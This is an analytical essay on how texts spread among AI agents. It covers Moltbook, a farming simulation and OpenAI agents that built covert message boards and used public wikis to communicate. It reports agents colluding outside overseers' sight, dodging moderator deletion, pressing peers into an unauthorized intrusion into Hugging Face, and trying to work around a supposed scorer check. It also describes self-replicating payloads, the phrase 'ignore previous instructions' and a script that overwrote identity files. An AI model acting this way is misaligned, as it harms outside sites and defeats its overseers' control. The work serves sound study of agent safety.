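Both models sent messages substantially more often with themed payloads than with plain ones. For example, an agent that loved books planned a file of recommendations with the plain payload, but wrote to another reader to recommend a novel with the themed one. The themed payloads may also have urged sharing more strongly, which could explain part of the increase.

### Does harm pay once people stop carrying the text?

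In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas argued that the harm a text does to people depends on how it spreads. If it persists through a long relationship between a user and a chatbot, the user has to keep coming back, so versions that put users in hospital should spread less. If it spreads through manifestos that users post, a user has to function only long enough to post, and a dramatic breakdown may attract readers. If it spreads through training data, the user is no longer needed after uploading it. When agents pass text to one another, copying can continue without anyone staying well, so Douglas concluded that selection against harm to people disappears.

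He considered it unclear whether this would lead to more harm. His one reason for thinking it might was that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. That comparison is weak because an animal virus that jumps to people multiplies inside the people it harms, whereas a text spreading among agents multiplies in the agents and not in the people it harms. We also hear mostly about the jumps from animals to people that turned out badly.

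Selection makes texts more harmful only if the more harmful versions leave more copies, so removing a penalty on harm is not enough. Let z in Price's equation be the harm that a text does to people. While people carry the text and harm disables them, the covariance between z and copying success is negative, and selection reduces average harm. If the covariance rises to zero, selection no longer changes the average, which then depends only on how texts change during copying. Those changes may well reduce harm, since agents often retell a payload in a form they find more acceptable.

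Text that harms an agent's owner can gain when the harm helps the text spread. The coding agents that took up AI supremacy dropped their owner's work and used their turns for recruitment, which gave the text more contacts. Deleting the owner's files doesn't help the text spread, and if the identity file is among them, the host's copy of the text is lost too. We should therefore expect texts that waste owners' money and computing time to gain more readily than texts that do damage unrelated to copying.

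Some selection against harm also remains when people no longer pass the text along. Models refuse to copy some harmful text, and harmful payloads spread less than harmless ones in experiments where no person carried the text. Owners, too, can switch off an agent that harms them. If a harmful text gets its hosts switched off in half the usual time, it must spread to new hosts twice as fast to keep up with a harmless one. Douglas listed people's control over models and platforms among the reasons his predictions might fail, and in the comments he called it fortunate that GPT-4o was a closed model that its maker could shut off.

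Owners can act only on harm they notice, and they may notice it late. If a text takes four hours to reach the next host and an owner takes three days to discover the damage, the text can go through 18 generations before the first host goes offline. Owners also have less reason to stop an agent that harms somebody else. Switching off agents therefore favours texts whose harm is slow, hidden or done to strangers. The payload that secretly labelled an owner's code is a mild example. One of Douglas's readers added that agents that earned the money for their own computing would escape much of this control, and that their need for money and influence would then shape which texts lasted.

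### When helping people costs copies

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates a population of agents that people can no longer control. Each run has 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna makes each farm's decisions based on a short written constitution.

In every round, an agent chooses a seed and then meets an agent with the other crop. The two see each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade, and they can make beer only if both agree. Each agent then divides its beer between giving it to humans and expanding its farm. Forty farms close and are replaced, and an existing farm's chance of winning a replacement is proportional to the beer it has put into expansion. A new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that won it. Agents also revise their constitutions after each round to record what they learned, and each farm has a one in four chance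 of having to rewrite a random principle from scratch.

Farms can't use the beer they give to humans to expand. Suppose generous farms give away half their beer, selfish farms keep all of theirs, and all farms have equal harvests and trade freely. A selfish farm then wins twice as many new farms as a generous one. At Chassang's replacement rate, selfish farms would grow from 1 percent of the population to more than half in 15 rounds, even if no agent revised its constitution.

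Chassang tested whether rules about trade could prevent this, using four starting constitutions:

- The altruist returns at least half its beer to humans and trades with anyone.
- The enforcer does the same but rejects partners who do not commit to returning at least 40 percent.
- The norm enforcer also rejects partners who are not selective in the same way about their own partners.
- The pragmatic norm enforcer returns half when its partner commits to sharing and 30 percent otherwise. If humans received less than 40 percent of all beer in the previous round, it relaxes its trading rules and requires only that a partner give something.

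Each constitution had ten runs of 100 rounds, with these average results:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Units of beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Chassang's mathematical model helps explain the order. Simple enforcement can break down because an agent loses nothing by not checking its partners while everybody shares. Once enough agents have stopped checking, selfish ones can trade freely. Norm enforcers prevent this by refusing to trade with agents that no longer check, so while such agents are rare, they find almost no partners. But norm enforcers also refuse many productive trades, which is why humans got hardly more beer from them than from simple enforcers.

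Norm enforcers are also vulnerable once their share of the population has fallen. Let u be the share of selfish farms and s the share of beer that enforcers give away, and suppose each type trades only with its own kind. A selfish farm finds a partner with probability u and keeps all its beer, so its expected investment is u. An enforcer's is (1 − s)(1 − u). If s is one half, selfish farms have the advantage once they exceed a third of the population. With repeated rare mutations between the two types, the long-run share of enforcers among N farms is at most (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹, which is about 0.2 percent for ten farms.

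The pragmatic rule is meant to avoid this trap. In the mathematical version, its followers share and exclude others only while they are a large majority, and otherwise behave like selfish farms. Under certain conditions and with very rare mutations, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. In the simulation, humans received a larger share at every stage than under the other enforcement rules, but the share still declined. Chassang attributes the decline to there being many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it.

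The decline was gradual. Under the first three constitutions, humans received about 6 percent of the beer between rounds 80 and 100. Many constitutions still mentioned humans by then, but the commitments had become weaker or conditional, or had been replaced by notes about seeds. Selection was not the only cause, because the revision step asked agents to learn from their results and could weaken a principle even on a farm that never won new land. Runs that gave every farm the same chance of expanding would show how much of the decline came from revision alone.

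The simulation assumes that whole agents replicate and that each new farm inherits a full constitution. Chassang made this choice to keep the analysis simple, but interprets a real incident among agents as closer to the spread of memes. This matters because a generous rule loses in this game only by leaving its farm less beer to buy new farms that carry the rule. If the rule spread as a message, an agent could give away half its beer and still persuade as many others, provided it had enough left to keep running and sending messages. A selfish rule could also spread this way before its farm grew.

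## What slowed the spread of ideas on a social network for agents?

The largest record of agents reading and answering one another outside a laboratory comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where only agents are supposed to post. Agents could post there without a person pasting in the text, many ran several times a day, and any agent could read any post. If automatic posting and short generations were enough to intensify selection, some text should have spread widely there.

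### How Moltbook grew

Moltbook opened in late January 2026, and most of its agents ran on OpenClaw. At each heartbeat, an agent fetched the site's current instructions, looked through recent posts, and decided whether to vote, comment or post in one of the topical forums, called submolts. Agents visited about every four hours, and some as often as every half hour.

More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026). They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity, and people around the world shared screenshots. Then the security firm Wiz found that anyone could open the site's database. The 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed by then belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each, and outsiders could post as any agent. The site went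 offline, and when it returned on February 3, every owner had to log in again.

The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many took part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. But Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, found only 47,379 agents that wrote anything in the 100 largest submolts during the first 23 days. The number active each day peaked early, at 12,029 on January 31. Posting peaked a week later, at 44,566 posts in a day, and then fell sharply. The October version of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

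By that time Moltbook seems to have belonged to Meta, the owner of Facebook, judging by its label in ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), a notice about a rival site. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that he wanted to connect billions of the company's own Muse agents in one network, according to Yildirim's *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (2026).

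### Who started the famous stories?

Ning Li used heartbeats to estimate which agents were acting on their own. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while people prompt agents at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of three, four and five hours give 0.25. Gaps of ten minutes, twenty minutes and eleven and a half hours have the same average but give about 1.6.

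Ning Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered two weeks, with 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents, but 82 percent of the agents had posted fewer than five times, too few to classify. Of the remaining 9,838, Li classified 15.3 percent as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear.

The next step was to trace six stories that had made Moltbook famous to their first authors, and to compare how common each was before and after the site went offline.

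| Story | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the story's share after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are conscious | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

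Ning Li concluded that people were behind the first four stories. The phrase "my human" came from the site's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The evidence on secret languages was too weak to determine their origin. None of the six stories began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing is only a rough guide to autonomy, however. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability q at each heartbeat, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts less often falls in the unclear group even with no human involved. An agent can also exceed 1 without human involvement. If it posts every half hour through an eight-hour day and its owner's computer is off for the other sixteen hours, it scores about 2.6. Conversely,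 a person can write a script that posts at regular intervals and so appears autonomous. The 15.3 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many agents were autonomous.

Ning Li's main check on the method was the restart, but it does little to confirm the method because the paper gives two conflicting accounts of who came back first. In one, 87.7 percent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which suggests that their owners were directing them. In the other, agents with regular timing resumed before people did, and they made up 47.9 percent of the agents active from February 3 to 6, compared with 9.2 percent just before. Agents look more regular over a few days than over two weeks, as Ning Li notes, so the 47.9 percent figure may be too high.

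Other sources give better evidence of human involvement than the timing data. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that were not on the site. His findings and the open database make it likely that people started most of the famous stories.

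Selection depends on whether agents copied a text after it was posted, though, and they can copy a text whoever wrote it. Ning Li found that 91 percent of the stories' appearances were in new posts, not in replies, and took this as a sign of broadcasting. But an agent that had taken up a story might well write a new post about it. The declines after the restart are also hard to interpret, since the phrase "my human" declined more than Crustafarianism even though the phrase came from the site's instructions. And talk of consciousness need not come from another agent, because models tend towards the subject on their own. The study undermines the best-known examples of ideas spreading among agents, but it does not measure how much copying agents did.

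### What agents kept of what they read

Dube and colleagues studied what happens to a post after an agent reads it by examining OpenClaw's software and the complete configuration of one Moltbook agent, Corvus. Each time the model ran, its input included about 25,300 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions, identity and memory files, and other records before any posts. A 200-token post added less than 0.8 percent.

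When a session ended, the software discarded the posts the agent had read, and the agent kept only what it had chosen to write about them in a memory file. Dube and colleagues call this "goldfish-horizon cognition" and use it to explain why conversations were shallow. Of 2.8 million comments, 94.7 percent replied directly to a post, and fewer than one in a thousand were three or more levels down.

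An agent that stores nothing can repeat a text only in the session in which it read that text, so forgetting reduces the text's contacts just as an owner's early reset does.

The site can make up for some of this. A post stays on Moltbook after its author has forgotten it, and another agent can read it, reuse it and post a new version. Dube and colleagues argue that the platform evolves in this way even though individual agents have almost no social memory. The forum then works as an external memory, much as subreddits stored seeds for Spiral users. This memory is imperfect because agents mostly see recent posts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that attention to posts on Moltbook fades over time much as it does on human forums.

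Forgetting did not affect the site's instructions, because agents fetched them again at every visit. Whoever controlled that file could reach every agent at each heartbeat, without any agent having to remember the text or pass it on. Before the restart, 17.2 percent of posts contained the "my human" language that the instructions encouraged, which is by far the largest effect of any shared text on Moltbook.

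The argument about memory rests on how the software works and on one agent's files. Nobody has tested it by giving some Moltbook agents a better memory and comparing what they and other agents passed on. A post's share of the context also doesn't measure its influence, since a single injected sentence can redirect an agent that has thousands of tokens of other instructions. The inspection does show that storage was not automatic. An agent had to write a text down to keep it, and few ordinary posts give an agent a reason to do so.

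### Do agents adapt to a forum or choose one that suits them?

If agents keep little of what they read, they should not grow more alike just because they share a forum. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, using an archive of 3.1 million posts and 179,062 agents from Moltbook's first 100 days. They closely studied 42 submolts, with 377,018 posts from 46,258 agents, and left out the huge general forum. They used a small model to convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the posts in each submolt were to one another each week.

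Posts became more alike in 23 of the 42 submolts, clearly so in 12, and clearly less alike in eight others. Across the whole site, posts grew more varied, and the vocabularies of different submolts diverged. Some forums, mostly smaller and more specialised ones, were thus developing their own language.

To test whether individual agents had changed, the researchers repeated the analysis on agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These agents did not converge significantly in any of the submolts that had converged overall. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the submolt they had chosen (0.47 on average) than to a different submolt picked at random (0.34). Agents whose posts were typical of their submolt also stayed active slightly longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40) and wrote more (8.1 posts a week against 6.8).

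Li, Han and colleagues conclude that forums acquired their own language mainly because suitable agents joined and stayed, and much less because agents learned it. Their result for long-standing agents is good evidence against slow learning over weeks, and it fits what Dube and colleagues found about memory.

The evidence that newcomers sort themselves is weaker, because a language model can adapt within a single session. An agent may have read a dozen posts in a submolt just before writing its first one there, and models readily imitate what they have just read, so its first post could match the forum because it copied the forum's style. Li, Han and colleagues did check that agents' stated interests didn't fully explain the match. First posts resembled the submolt more than the agents' profile descriptions did, and even agents with uninformative profiles matched their submolts. But instant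 imitation would produce both results. Comparing what the same agent writes in two submolts on the same day would help, since its style should stay much the same if agents sort themselves and change with the forum if they imitate. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) also mentions research in which agents shifted their content towards whatever received upvotes, so some adaptation probably occurs.

Sorting can look like contagion. If a phrase rises from 5 to 20 percent of the posts in a submolt, agents may have copied it from one another, or agents whose identity files already favoured it may have joined while others left. In the second case, selection acts on the agents, probably through their owners, who decide how long each agent runs. Most claims about memes on Moltbook rest on phrase counts, which cannot distinguish copying from sorting.

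### The search for a text that spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for chains of copying. They started with 1.4 million Moltbook posts written up to March 18, 2026, and halved the collection by removing every post that mentioned mbc-20, a token that was the subject of a spam campaign. They searched the remaining posts for phrases such as "repost this", "modify your soul" and "ignore previous instructions", and found about 35,000 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as real attempts to start something self-spreading. They then looked for later posts that shared a link, an unusual name, a run of ten words or a similar overall meaning with any of these attempts.

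The most prominent attempt was an invitation for agents to post in a submolt called m/askmoltys, with instructions to append the complete invitation to that post and all future ones and to save the rule in their memory. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular pace, probably all under one person's control, wrote most of the posts that followed. Some other agents did follow the instructions, but their posts ended soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. This is what one would expect if the seven accounts kept recruiting agents directly and those agents recruited almost no others.

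Most of the other clusters followed the same pattern. Crustafarianism was a partial exception, because other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. Some of that activity may have come from owners who had read about the religion in the news. Crustafarianism also had an installation command that replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the church's version. But fewer than ten posts by other agents contained the command, so the new files evidently did not make agents pass it on.

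Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a rough analysis. It could find only texts with explicit requests to be copied in public posts, so it would have missed ideas that agents repeated because they liked them, or that they passed on in private messages. Still, the analysis makes it unlikely that an explicit payload reached many agents by spreading from one to another.

To test whether a better payload could have done so, the team built a local copy of Moltbook called Clawstagram. Six agents running on larger models first filled it with posts and comments. The team then made the payload the latest post, so that a new agent visiting the site was sure to see it. If the agent saved the payload in its files, the team wiped its context, moved the site's clock forward two hours, added new posts and let the agent return. Whatever the agent then posted to spread the idea became the payload for the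 next new agent.

The team searched for posts on Clawstagram with the same kinds of automated search that had produced payloads able to survive many hops in private conversations. They found posts that could convert a first agent running on Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, but none whose host went on to convert a second agent, even when the agents had an undefined SOUL.md and the payload was harmless. The other posts a host had read influenced what it wrote, which led to diluted reposts like the welcome message described earlier.

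Only a payload that relied on software had any success. The agent had to run an installation script, which overwrote the agent's identity file with an exact copy of the payload. Over one hop, about 60 percent of attempts succeeded with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5 percent with GPT-5.4. The payload failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test the payload over several hops.

Clawstagram had fewer agents than Moltbook, the site it copied. This could have made spreading harder, because a returning host might recognise the same names and see no point in telling them again. But every payload on Clawstagram had a guaranteed reader, which isn't true of posts on a busy site. Papadopoulos and colleagues think payloads spread more easily on Clawstagram than they would on Moltbook.

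### Where each obstacle acts

Platform friction is anything in a channel that slows onward copying or makes it less likely. The table lists eight kinds of friction, the step of the agent's cycle that each mainly affects, and something that could offset each kind.

| Friction | What it mainly lowers | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing posts | Contacts and acceptance | Rankings that keep a popular post in view |
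| Distrust of strangers | Acceptance | A more susceptible model, or a familiar sender |
| Short memory | Storage | Copies that remain on the site |
| Owners' control | Onward posting | Owners who seldom look |
| Account checks | Contacts | Hosts that have already passed the checks |
| Rate limits | Speed | Many hosts that each post a little |
| Moderation | Contacts | Wording that changes from copy to copy |
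| Cost of running a model | Speed and onward posting | A company that pays to attract users |

Some of these frictions mattered more than others. Clawstagram had no spam campaign, moderators or impatient owners, yet its payloads still failed at the second hop. Distrust, competing posts and inaccurate reposting were apparently enough to stop them. In its first days, Moltbook had hardly any account checks or rate limits. According to Ning Li, one person could control hundreds of agents and post thousands of times a minute, so stricter rules cannot explain why texts failed to spread in those days.

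Competing posts reduce a text's readership when they come from bots that write without reading, but not when the site simply grows. The average number of readers per post equals the number of posts that agents read for each one they write. If they read twenty for each one, the average post has twenty readers, whether the site has a thousand agents or a million. If agents came across posts at random, the mbc-20 campaign, which made up half of all posts, would have halved the readership of everything else. A good ranking could still bring a promising text to readers, but this seldom happened on Moltbook. Ning Li found that 85.9 percent of first contacts between agents took place under new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.5 percent under trending ones.

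Most agents posted too rarely to spread an idea much, even if they adopted it. In Dube and colleagues' data, the busiest tenth of agents wrote 92 percent of all posts and comments, while the others averaged about six each in 23 days. The busiest 1 percent averaged about 5,100, but many of those accounts were probably scripts, which posts cannot persuade. Many agents also stopped posting. Of 629 agents that Ning Li had classified as autonomous in the first days, 474 did not post in the following period, perhaps because their owners had only been trying them out. When an owner abandons an agent, it also stops spreading any payload in its files.

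Cost gives owners a reason to run agents less often. Each time an agent wakes, it uses 25,300 tokens of overhead before it reads anything. That adds up to at least 150,000 tokens a day for an agent that wakes every four hours, and 1.2 million for one that wakes every half hour. When agents wake less often, each generation of ideas takes longer. Cost could quickly become less of an obstacle if someone other than the owner pays. Yildirim reports that Meta does not charge all Muse users up front, partly because it wants enough users for its network of agents.

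Moderators can remove a text from view, but often only after many agents have had the chance to read it. Four accounts that appear to have worked together wrote 118,199 comments on February 5. Their share of all comments then fell from 32.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Ning Li attributes the drop to an intervention by the site but doesn't describe it, and the accounts may have stopped on their own. A duplicate filter would have caught few of their comments, which were more varied than those of ordinary agents. Such a filter would also catch few copies of a payload that each host rewords, although rewording makes the payload less likely to work.

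Papadopoulos and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether anyone needs a self-spreading text on an open forum. Any post there can reach any agent, so someone with a message can flood the site with automated posts, as Moltbook's spammers did, which is easier than persuading agents to repeat it. Successful replicators may therefore be absent partly because people with an easier method put little effort into making them. Flooding also provides little evidence about selection, because the number of copies depends on the spammer's budget and hardly at all on the text.

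Flooding has an advantage over self-spreading text only when a site's rules are weak. If a site limits how much each account can post and checks who owns each one, a spammer needs thousands of verified accounts. A self-spreading text uses the accounts of the agents it converts, and a thousand agents posting once a day each would stay under almost any limit. Those agents may also belong to other networks that the spammer cannot enter. A flood lasts only as long as somebody keeps it going, and the one in m/askmoltys ended when its seven accounts stopped posting.

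## Do those obstacles hold when agents make their own channels?

Agents on Moltbook had little use for most of what they read. In the spring and summer of 2026, two groups of OpenAI's agents had better reasons to read one another's messages. OpenAI was running them on difficult tasks and had not meant them to communicate, but each group found a place to leave messages that could help the others.

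### The July message board

In July, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but they all fetched software from one server, and some discovered that they could leave notes there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way between July 8 and July 13. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and took a while to catch some of its errors.

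Agents had built such a board before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left a note on the server on May 12 asking for a file. Other agents found notes like it the next day and added their own. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, after an outage, and replaced it with one that held none of the old messages. Testing resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents started two new boards, about five hours apart. The second, whose founder did not know about the first, became far more popular. The founder opened it by asking for ideas about a task that it had concluded was impossible, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

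### What passed from agent to agent

The founder believed that a scorer would read each agent's transcript and disqualify any answer the agent had reached in the wrong way. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The founder sent it a file of notes and told it that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", the board's term for the supposed check. This successor then directed hundreds of agents in projects meant to deal with the check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented one. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent could come back and tell the others how it had been scored.

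The belief also helped recruiters. Agents that thought the check would already disqualify them called themselves "poisoned" and felt they had little to lose. Recruiters asked these agents to risk ruining their own tasks with experiments that might give the others useful information. One agent agreed, then tried to put its experiment off for two hours. Another told it to honour its commitment, since it was poisoned anyway, and the first agent apparently went ahead.

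While the successor was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to the successor. Agents also came to share a few words for keeping out of one another's way, among them HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP. When one agent asked for consent or a veto before emailing a stranger, another vetoed the email, and the first did not send it. The system worked less well when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and carried on.

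Mailboxes have the best-documented history. On the evening of July 9, an agent made a folder for messages to itself and announced it, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, a second agent struggled with the number of entries on the board and came up with the same idea, apparently on its own. Its inbox slowly filled. About eight hours after that, another inbox appeared, and within seven minutes a different agent had inspected it and copied the naming pattern for its own inbox. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found for mailboxes. By July 13, agents had sent almost 20,000 messages through them.

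On July 11, the board's main project became an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After one agent reported a first success, participation rose from about 20 percent of the active agents to over 90 percent, and newcomers joined very quickly. A few agents held back. One called the project malicious and stayed out, and another took part but avoided actions it considered too dangerous. Many more recognised that the project was outside their task and joined anyway. One of them reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the intrusion.

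The 90 percent figure isn't p, the chance that a contact becomes a host, because an agent can join a project without bringing in anyone else. It also covers only agents that took part in the board, and most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test did not.

### The programmers' wiki

The other group left a public record. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, September 4, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits by agents to DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. Independent researchers found the edits in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. The agents were taking timed tests and left questions and answers for others taking the same test. The researchers think they were a separate group from the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Fortune (2026). On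 September 9, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) reported that agents had used more than ten other sites in similar ways.

According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a moderator noticed the edits on June 2 and began to clean up. On June 19, agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names that began with ZZZ. One agent posted a notice telling readers which page to try if the current one vanished. An agent that plans around an obstacle can produce such a backup in one step, without any selection among page names.

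The moderator usually deleted pages long after agents had stopped using them. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports that half of the agents were active for two hours or less and that a typical page was in use for about one hour. The median time from a page's creation to its deletion was about fifteen days, and when the agents left on June 22, only 292 of 4,024 pages had been deleted. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) reports a large drop in a page's activity after the moderator deleted it, but some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because agents usually finished with a page within an hour or so.

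### How closely the wiki's agents copied

The agents on the wiki remembered nothing after their runs, so anything that passed from one group to the next had to pass through the pages. The record also shows what each agent could have seen before it wrote, which made it possible for De Marzo and colleagues to measure copying directly. They studied 1,201 usernames and, among other things, 17 pairs of rival forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question of a test. For each pair they fitted

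P₁ = μ₁ + (1 − μ₁ − μ₂)ρ₁

where P₁ is the chance that a newcomer writes form 1, ρ₁ is that form's share of the uses already on the page, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the chances of writing each form out of habit, whatever the page shows. The two habits added up to 0.09 on average for terms coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for matters such as capital letters and number formats. The rest was copying in proportion to what was visible.

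These numbers determine how long the effect of an accident can last. Suppose each group of agents copies only from the group before it. A form's share then moves towards μ₁/(μ₁ + μ₂), which depends only on the model's habits, and each group multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − μ₁ − μ₂. After ten groups, 39 percent of the original gap is left for coined terms but only 4 percent for capitals and number formats. Whoever writes first can therefore influence the wiki's new vocabulary for a good while, but the model's habits soon determine its typography.

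De Marzo and colleagues modeled usernames on the assumption that no name is better than another. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces, such as "Scout" or "Research", copying each piece from one of the last thirty names 93 percent of the time and inventing it otherwise. The model predicted 252 distinct pieces, with the most common appearing in 477 names. The real figures were 256 and 432. In this model, some variants become common by luck, which biologists call drift. The names had descent and variation, but selection isn't needed to explain the pattern.

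### Evolution among texts, or one model many times over?

Chassang's farming simulation copies whole agents, but he interprets the July board as evolution among memes in Dawkins's sense. He looks for three ingredients: agents whose decisions affect one another, instructions that change as agents add to them, and success that lets agents spread those changes. The first two are easy to find. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its original task into work for the swarm. For the third, he points to the mistaken belief handed to the successor and to the successor's recruitment of others. He thinks visible successes and access to the board let some agents persuade others to adopt their outlook. He notes that the official reports do not suggest that agents made full copies of themselves, so he infers that ideas multiplied instead.

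These facts show that text passed between agents and changed what they did. Selection also requires competing versions, some of which spread more because of their content. In the example of the mistaken belief, the successor received only one account of the scorer, so we don't know how well a correct account would have competed with it. The rush to the Hugging Face project is better evidence, because several projects competed for agents and the one with a reported success drew the most. But hundreds of agents could read the same few announcements, and if they all judged the news alike, they would all have joined even if no agent had copied the news to another.

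The agents had good reason to judge it alike. About 95 percent of those in the intrusion ran on a single unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had impossible tasks and wanted the same information. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. An automated classifier sorted a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time by their reasons for joining. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. These categories overlap and the investigators did not check them in detail, but the results suggest that most agents had reasons of their own to join.

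The rival explanation is that many copies of one model with similar tasks will agree and cooperate without selection among texts. It also covers some apparent cases of inheritance. The agents got their idea of the scorer from the published paper on ExploitGym, so the successor might have reached the same conclusion without the founder's notes. Their names were nearly the same, but the founder had taken its name from the task, which the successor shared. Both new boards of July 8 appeared after OpenAI had erased the old messages.

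Training could also pass ideas from old agents to new ones, even if every message had been deleted. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed, so the habit of looking for other agents' notes may have entered its weights. Willison suggests something similar for the wiki, where agents may have learned in training which site to visit. This kind of transmission would not show up in counts of copied messages.

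One model's habits can't explain everything, however, because the agents also inherited some conventions from the text in front of them. On the wiki, two uses of a convention agreed more often when they were on the same page than when they were on different pages. Copying would produce that difference, but a shared habit would not. The July agents began their messages with the letters "zz", as the founder had, while the two messages that Wijk and colleagues quote from the slightly older board do not. A later group that rediscovered the July board adopted the first group's practice of signing messages cryptographically.

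Inheritance still produces only drift unless agents prefer better variants, and they may be poor at doing so. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compares language-model agents with people and with standard learning algorithms in a shared search for high-scoring locations. The language-model agents copied most often, but the correlation between how much an agent copied and how well it scored was only 0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the algorithms. If agents on a message board copy in the same way, being useful would help a text spread less than one might expect.

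### Data that could separate the explanations

The three explanations predict different results in experiments that nobody has yet run on these boards:

| Test | Only the model's habits matter | Agents copy without preference | Selection acts on the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start several boards with the same model and tasks | The same terms and beliefs appear on each | Boards differ according to who wrote first | The same variants tend to win wherever they appear |
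| Show newcomers more of one variant | Little change | Uptake rises in line with its share | Some variants gain more than their share |
| Plant an arbitrary term that the model would not invent | It disappears | It lasts for a time by luck | It spreads or vanishes depending on its features |

Researchers could also learn more from the existing records. To draw a family tree of the messages on the July board, they would need to know which earlier messages the writer of each one had read. Wijk and colleagues traced parts of the history of the mailboxes and a few other inventions, with AI agents doing much of the searching. With enough such trees, researchers could compare variants that did the same job and were equally visible, and see whether one consistently left more descendants.

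A modest advantage would be easy to miss. Suppose two forms are equally visible but newcomers choose the better one 60 percent of the time. With a hundred observations, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so this preference would be barely distinguishable from an even split. But if it held in every generation, the better form would grow from 5 percent of uses to more than half in eight generations. The drift model's good fit to the wiki therefore doesn't rule out selection, especially on beliefs and advice, which De Marzo and colleagues did not test.

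### Which obstacles failed and which were missing

Isolation failed because the agents shared a server that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. They needed only a place where one agent could write and another could read, not a forum. In the wiki case, a site that had been nearly dormant for years was enough.

Deletion didn't stop the messaging, though it may have worked better against particular texts. Agents had a new board within days after OpenAI wiped the server, but they had to start it with new messages. To stop the practice, OpenAI would have had to remove the shared place to write, the reason to write there or the model's readiness to do so. In both incidents, most of the activity seems to have ended when the agents' runs did. A large share of the July agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, a week before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity.

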